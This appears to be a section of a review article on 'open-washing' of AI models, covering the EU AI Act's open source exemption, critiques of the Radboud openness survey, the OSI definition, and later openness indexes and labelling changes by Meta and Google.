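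The timing also makes it hard to explain open-washing by the Act. Meta called Llama 2 open source seven months before the draft that Liesenfeld and Dingemanse quote, and two years before the duties applied. Willison (2025), in *Maybe Meta’s Llama claims to be open source*, wondered whether the Act was the reason Meta kept using the label. Willison then added a comment from Steve O'Grady, who noted that Meta had misused the term long before the Act, in a 2017 dispute over its licence for React, a tool for building websites.

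Meta may have been anticipating an exemption in 2023, since large companies were already lobbying for one that summer, as Widder, Whittaker and West described. But open-washing began before the law, so the exemption may have strengthened a motive companies already had, and it cannot explain most of what the survey found.

The survey records what companies disclosed but not why, so Liesenfeld and Dingemanse infer the reasons. They write that vague descriptions of data are "obviously designed to evade legal scrutiny", but a company might also want to hide its choice of data from competitors, or might not have the right to share other people's texts. Developers who had tuned someone else's model often had nothing to disclose. Fear of lawsuits is a likely reason for a company like Meta, which knows what it trained on and has a lot of money to lose, but openness scores cannot distinguish that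 reason from the others.

### Open-washing as a legal strategy

In *Red Teaming AI Policy*, Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) treat open-washing as one of many ways companies could get around the AI Act. Their subject is "avoision", a blend of "avoidance" and "evasion". They count a practice as avoision if it complies with the letter of the law, defeats the law's purpose and benefits the company. One of their historical examples is a 2001 car that Chrysler designed to count as a light truck under American environmental rules.

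Yew and colleagues see the open source exemption as a bargain in which the EU relaxes its rules and the company contributes something useful to European research and business in return. A company open-washes when it takes the exemption but gives little back, for example by withholding documentation or restricting access. They add two methods that nobody had yet studied. A company could release a model that is too expensive for most others to run, or one without the safety filters that a European firm would need to use it lawfully.

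Liesenfeld and Dingemanse wrote before the guidelines appeared, and complained that the Act did not define a free and open source licence. The guidelines have since dealt with restrictive licences and, to some extent, with sign-up forms. They allow a company to withhold its training code and data, and do not limit how expensive a model may be to run.

Yew and colleagues cite estimates that full compliance with the Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems and models. The exemption removes only part of the compliance work, and even the full €400,000 would be small for Meta or Google. A start-up has more reason to care about the paperwork. A large company probably benefits more from not having to prepare a detailed account of its training data for the authorities.

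The study does not show that any company has done this. Yew and colleagues present the strategies as hypotheses and say there is little documentation so far of avoision under the Act. Their account of the bargain draws on Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, so it develops the earlier argument but does not independently confirm it.

The evidence on lobbying is similarly thin. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse mention attempts to promote simple licence-based definitions but cite no source. Their one example of lobbying over the summary template is a 2023 position paper by four non-profits, including Creative Commons and LAION, and two companies, GitHub and Hugging Face. In *Case-in-Point*, a discussion on the Open Source Initiative's forum, a contributor suspected that Meta had promoted the term in Europe to obtain the exemption. The contributor pointed to the timing but produced no documents.

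In 2024, European regulation did affect Meta's releases of the models it called open source, though in a different way. According to TechInformed's *Meta curbs EU AI roll out due to regulations*, a Meta spokesperson said in July that the company would release a multimodal Llama model "but not in the EU", and blamed the unpredictability of European regulation.

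## Reception, criticism and later surveys (2024 to 2026)

*Nature* published Gibney's article about the paper on 19 June 2024, within weeks of the conference in Rio. In it, two outside experts praised the survey: Abeba Birhane, a cognitive scientist at Trinity College Dublin, and Amanda Brock, who runs OpenUK, a British non-profit for open technology. Birhane was a sympathetic reader; Dingemanse credits her and her colleagues with describing one of the tactics the survey criticises, in which a company makes a vague statement about its training data instead of documenting it.

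Google told Gibney that it was precise about its language. It had used that phrase before the survey, in *Building Open Models Responsibly in the Gemini Era* (2024), a blog post that accompanied Gemma's release in February. Google wrote there that an open source licence lets people use a product without restriction, which is risky when those people are malicious. Gemma's users had to agree to avoid harmful uses, so Google called the model "open" rather than "open source". The word "open" alone has no agreed meaning, so any company can apply it as it likes.

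### A threshold or a scale

An agreed definition would make such arguments easier to settle, and the OSI had been consulting on one for AI since 2022. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse had contributed in October 2023. After the paper came out, Dingemanse summarised it in the OSI forum discussion *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable* and questioned "the wisdom of focusing on a binary definition". Dingemanse added that a definition vague about datasets risked being "toothless", because makers lagged furthest behind on datasets.

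The OSI's Open Source AI Definition, published in October 2024, classes a system as either open source or not. According to Paris, Moon and Guo's *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI* (2025), the maker must release the code, the weights and "data information" on terms that let anyone study, modify and share the system and use it for any purpose. Data information means a description of the training data that would allow a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. The maker can keep the data itself private.

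The compromise is partly practical, because developers often have no right to republish the texts they train on, and even Liesenfeld and Dingemanse accept some exceptions. But without the data, or at least a complete list of its contents, outsiders cannot check what a model was trained on. Paris and colleagues report that much of the criticism of the definition concerns this gap.

A yes-or-no definition suits people who have to make yes-or-no decisions, whereas a score such as 9.5 out of 14 doesn't help them until someone chooses a cutoff. The AI Act either exempts a model from the documentation duties or does not. A public body that wants to buy open source AI needs a condition that bidders can meet and a court can check. Developers need to know before a release what they must publish.

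A threshold also puts very different models in the same category. BLOOMZ and Llama 2 both fail the OSI's definition because of their licences, yet BLOOMZ scored 12 points in the survey and Llama 2 scored 3. A buyer told only that neither was open source would not learn of this difference. Dingemanse and Liesenfeld (2025) compare openness to press freedom, which researchers rank by combining political, legal and cultural measures. On a scale, a company also gets some credit for improving, even if it does not intend to meet the full definition.

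Regulators could use both, with a minimum for the label and a published account of everything above and below it. The G7's digital ministers moved in this direction on 29 May 2026, when they approved a typology of AI openness to which the OSI had contributed. According to *Open source in the AI age* (2026), a discussion on the forum of EOLE, a European event on open source law, the typology requires makers of open source AI to publish their training data unless sharing is legally or technically impossible, and to give information about whatever is missing. This rule is stricter than the OSI's definition and closer to what Dingemanse had asked for.

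### Objections to the charge

Dirk Riehle, a German professor who studies open source companies, objects to the accusation of openwashing itself. In a short essay from December 2024, *What is “openwashing” (in software)?*, he writes that supporters of community-run projects use the word to shame companies that publish software under an open source licence but keep control of its development. For example, such a company may accept outside contributions only from people who sign over their copyright. The OSI's software definition permits this because it covers the licence, not how people work. He predicts that shaming these companies will drive investors to other kinds of software business and leave everyone with less open source software.

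Riehle gives no data and does not discuss AI. The companies in the essay release their source code under a proper open source licence. Meta neither released Llama 2's source code nor used such a licence, so the defence doesn't cover Meta. It works better for Mistral 7B, which has a standard open source licence. Mistral lost some points on peer review and other requirements that the OSI has never set for software.

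Paris and colleagues have a different complaint, that people who discuss openness in AI have taken their idea of it from software and made it too narrow. To find other meanings of the word, they searched three databases for academic articles with "open" or "openness" in the title and kept 224,123 abstracts from 1980 to 2024. They used software to group these into 80 topics and picked out 98 concepts, among them open surgery, open markets and open education. They collected at least five scholarly definitions of each concept and sorted these by theme. They found that people debating openness in AI, by comparison, say much about access and inspection but little about autonomy, fairness or diversity.

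Paris and colleagues also distinguish three ways of defining openness, by a system's properties, by what people can do with it, and by its effects on society. The Radboud survey uses properties, while they recommend using all three. Yet they grant that anyone can verify a property such as a model card, while a system that everybody can properly study may be unattainable. A critic accusing a company of open-washing can therefore prove that it has withheld its training data, but would struggle to prove that it has failed to democratise AI. A broader idea of openness would also give companies more ways to present themselves as open. A harder objection to answer is their other warning, that without a consensus on what openness in AI means, people will disagree about which companies are guilty of open-washing.

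*When Openness Fails* (Paris and Rismani, 2025) is a brief position paper on the effects of openness. It presents no data and adapts five lessons from system safety, the branch of engineering that studies how accidents arise from interactions between people, machines and institutions. In its invented example, an organisation releases a language model for a minority dialect with its weights, code, training data, documentation and a licence for any use. The dialect's speakers may still lack the money or skills to adapt the model, may not know that "open source" means they are allowed to change it, or may need the organisation's constant help to keep it running.

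Such a model would score well under Radboud's criteria and still fail the people it was meant for. Widder, Whittaker and West had made a similar point about computing power. A company cannot control the price of chips or its users' education, but it decides what to publish. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse measure what the company is responsible for, which is the right thing to examine when judging whether its advertising is honest. The invented case also gives no reason to withhold anything, since withholding the training data would not help the speakers.

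The best evidence that users may not share the survey's priorities comes from r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum for people who run models on their own computers. For *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), Lee, Howison and colleagues collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to find relevant topics, and then one researcher coded some of the most discussed threads by hand. They give the size of this sample as 134 posts and 2,270 comments in one place and 124 posts and 14,813 comments in another.

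The forum's members knew what was missing from many releases. Some insisted that a model was open source only if others could rebuild it from its data and code. Others thought open code for running the model was enough, and compared the weights to a program's icons, which open source licences had never covered. A more pragmatic group cared mainly about what they could do with the weights, such as keep private data on their own machines, avoid unannounced updates and adapt a model to their needs. One member called the source of a language model "economically useless", since few people could afford to retrain it. Others noted that the commercial limits in the licences would never affect them.

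Lee and colleagues conclude that critics should use the word "open-washing" more precisely, because partial openness is "neither obscured nor passively accepted" on the forum. But experienced hobbyists are among the people least likely to be misled by a label. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse were worried about journalists, the public and lawmakers, and a study of this forum cannot test what those groups understand. The study also doesn't count how many members held each view. The pragmatists' arguments support releasing weights, not using the name "open source", because Llama would have been just as useful to them if Meta had called it open weight.

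In the developer survey for Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent of 1,411 respondents named high infrastructure or computing costs as an obstacle to using open models, and 17 per cent named poor documentation or learning resources. The published list of answers does not include missing training data, so the survey does not show how many would have chosen it.

### The European Open Source AI Index

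Liesenfeld and Dingemanse continued to rate models after publishing the paper. In February 2025 they relaunched their leaderboard, which had grown to more than 50 models, as the European Open Source AI Index. A small team of academics and community members maintains it at Radboud University. Visitors can search, filter and compare models instead of reading one large table. On 27 August 2026 the main list had 123 systems, most of them text generators.

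In April 2025 the team introduced three performance classes (Limited, Full and Latest) so that visitors can look for an open model within a class. The licence test also became stricter. According to the European Open Source AI Index in July 2025, a project needs OSI-approved licences for all its parts, while the 2024 paper had also accepted Responsible AI Licences. The filters on the 2026 site cover 12 features and leave out software packages and API access, although the count is still 14 dimensions on other pages and 15 in the launch announcement.

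The table compares the positions of selected systems on two dates.

| System | Maker | July 2025 (of 99) | August 2026 (of 123) |
|---|---|---|---|
| YuLan-Mini | Gaoling School of Artificial Intelligence | 2 | 1 |
| Apertus | Swiss AI Initiative | Not listed | 2 |
| BLOOMZ | BigScience | 3 | 3 |
| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI | 1 | 4 |
| Poro | Silo AI and partners | 4 | 25 |
| GPT OSS | OpenAI | Not listed | 61 |
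| Gemma | Google | 60 | 83 |
| Llama 4 | Meta | 63 | 86 |
| Llama 3 | Meta | 90 | 117 |
| Qwen | Alibaba | 54 | 118 |
| Lumo | Proton | Not listed | 123 |

These positions are only a rough guide. Long stretches of both lists run in reverse alphabetical order, which suggests that many systems are tied. The team also replaces old versions with new ones under the same name. Poro fell 21 places after a version based on Meta's Llama replaced Poro 34B.

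In the latest European Open Source AI Index, research groups and public projects still hold the top places, and most of the companies that did badly in 2024 are still far down. Meta's five main Llama entries rank between 86th and 117th. But two of its lesser-known systems, the speech recogniser Omnilingual ASR and the small language model MobileLLM, rank 16th and 17th, so a large company can evidently publish much more about a model when it chooses to. Lumo, a chat assistant from the Swiss company Proton, is in last place. In August 2025 the team accused Proton of setting "a new record in open-washing".

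Xwin-LM's change in rank raises doubts about individual marks. It came last among the open systems in 2024, with a single point, and ranked 59th in August 2026, although the index still lists Llama 2 as its base model. Its developers may have published more since 2024, or reviewers may have corrected earlier mistakes.

### Two outside checks

Two organisations outside the Radboud work have also measured openness. One of them, Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that tests AI models, launched its index on 1 December 2025. The index awards points for the weights, the data from the earlier and later stages of training, and the training method, considering both access and licensing. OLMo came first with 89 out of 100, and Nvidia's Nemotron Nano 9B v2 scored 67. Artificial Analysis cited OpenAI's gpt-oss models as an example of downloadable weights under a standard open source licence "but minimal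 disclosure otherwise".

This agrees with the Radboud survey on its main points. OLMo had also come first there in 2024, and both groups found that makers share weights far more readily than data. Artificial Analysis does not list peer-reviewed papers or software packages among the areas it rates, so OLMo's lead does not depend on those two disputed dimensions. Like the Radboud survey, the new index rates only what makers disclose.

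Mozilla reviewed sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none came with the data information the OSI's definition requires. The choice of models probably explains why this result is harsher than Artificial Analysis's. Mozilla's chief technology officer, Raffi Krikorian, introduces the same report by praising a Swiss public consortium that released its model's weights, data and training code, so well-documented models do exist, though the sixteen apparently included none. Mozilla prints the ten points of the OSI's older software definition beside this finding, although the requirement for data information comes from the 2024 definition for AI.

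### "Open source" or "open weight"?

Meta has changed its wording since the survey. It had announced Llama 2 and Llama 3 as open source, but it used "open-weight" in the title of its 2026 announcement, *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date*. Meta also describes a second model, Muse Glimmer, as open-weight. The term suits Muse Spark Open, whose licence, according to *Open source in the AI age*, includes commercial restrictions. It is unknown whether the 2024 paper influenced Meta's choice.

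In April 2026, Google announced that Gemma 4 would use the Apache 2.0 licence, without the restrictions on use that Google had defended two years earlier (*Gemma 4*, 2026). This removes one objection to calling Gemma open source, but a licence does not provide information about training data.

Two companies are too few to show a trend, and the wider evidence is mixed. Gabriel Toscano, a master's student at Duke University, searched for the tags "open" and "open source" on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, and studied about 20,000 models. Nearly 60 per cent of those labelled "open" had no licence, according to the Open Source Initiative's *State of the Source at ATO 2025* (2025), so users could not easily tell what they were allowed to do. Toscano could not say whether the omissions were deliberate, and because he studied the models at a single moment, his results cannot show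 whether makers now write "open weight" more often.

The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) notes that people still often use "open weights" and "open source" interchangeably. Even Mozilla, which warns readers that open weights are not open source, put "open source AI" in the title of a report largely about models with downloadable weights.
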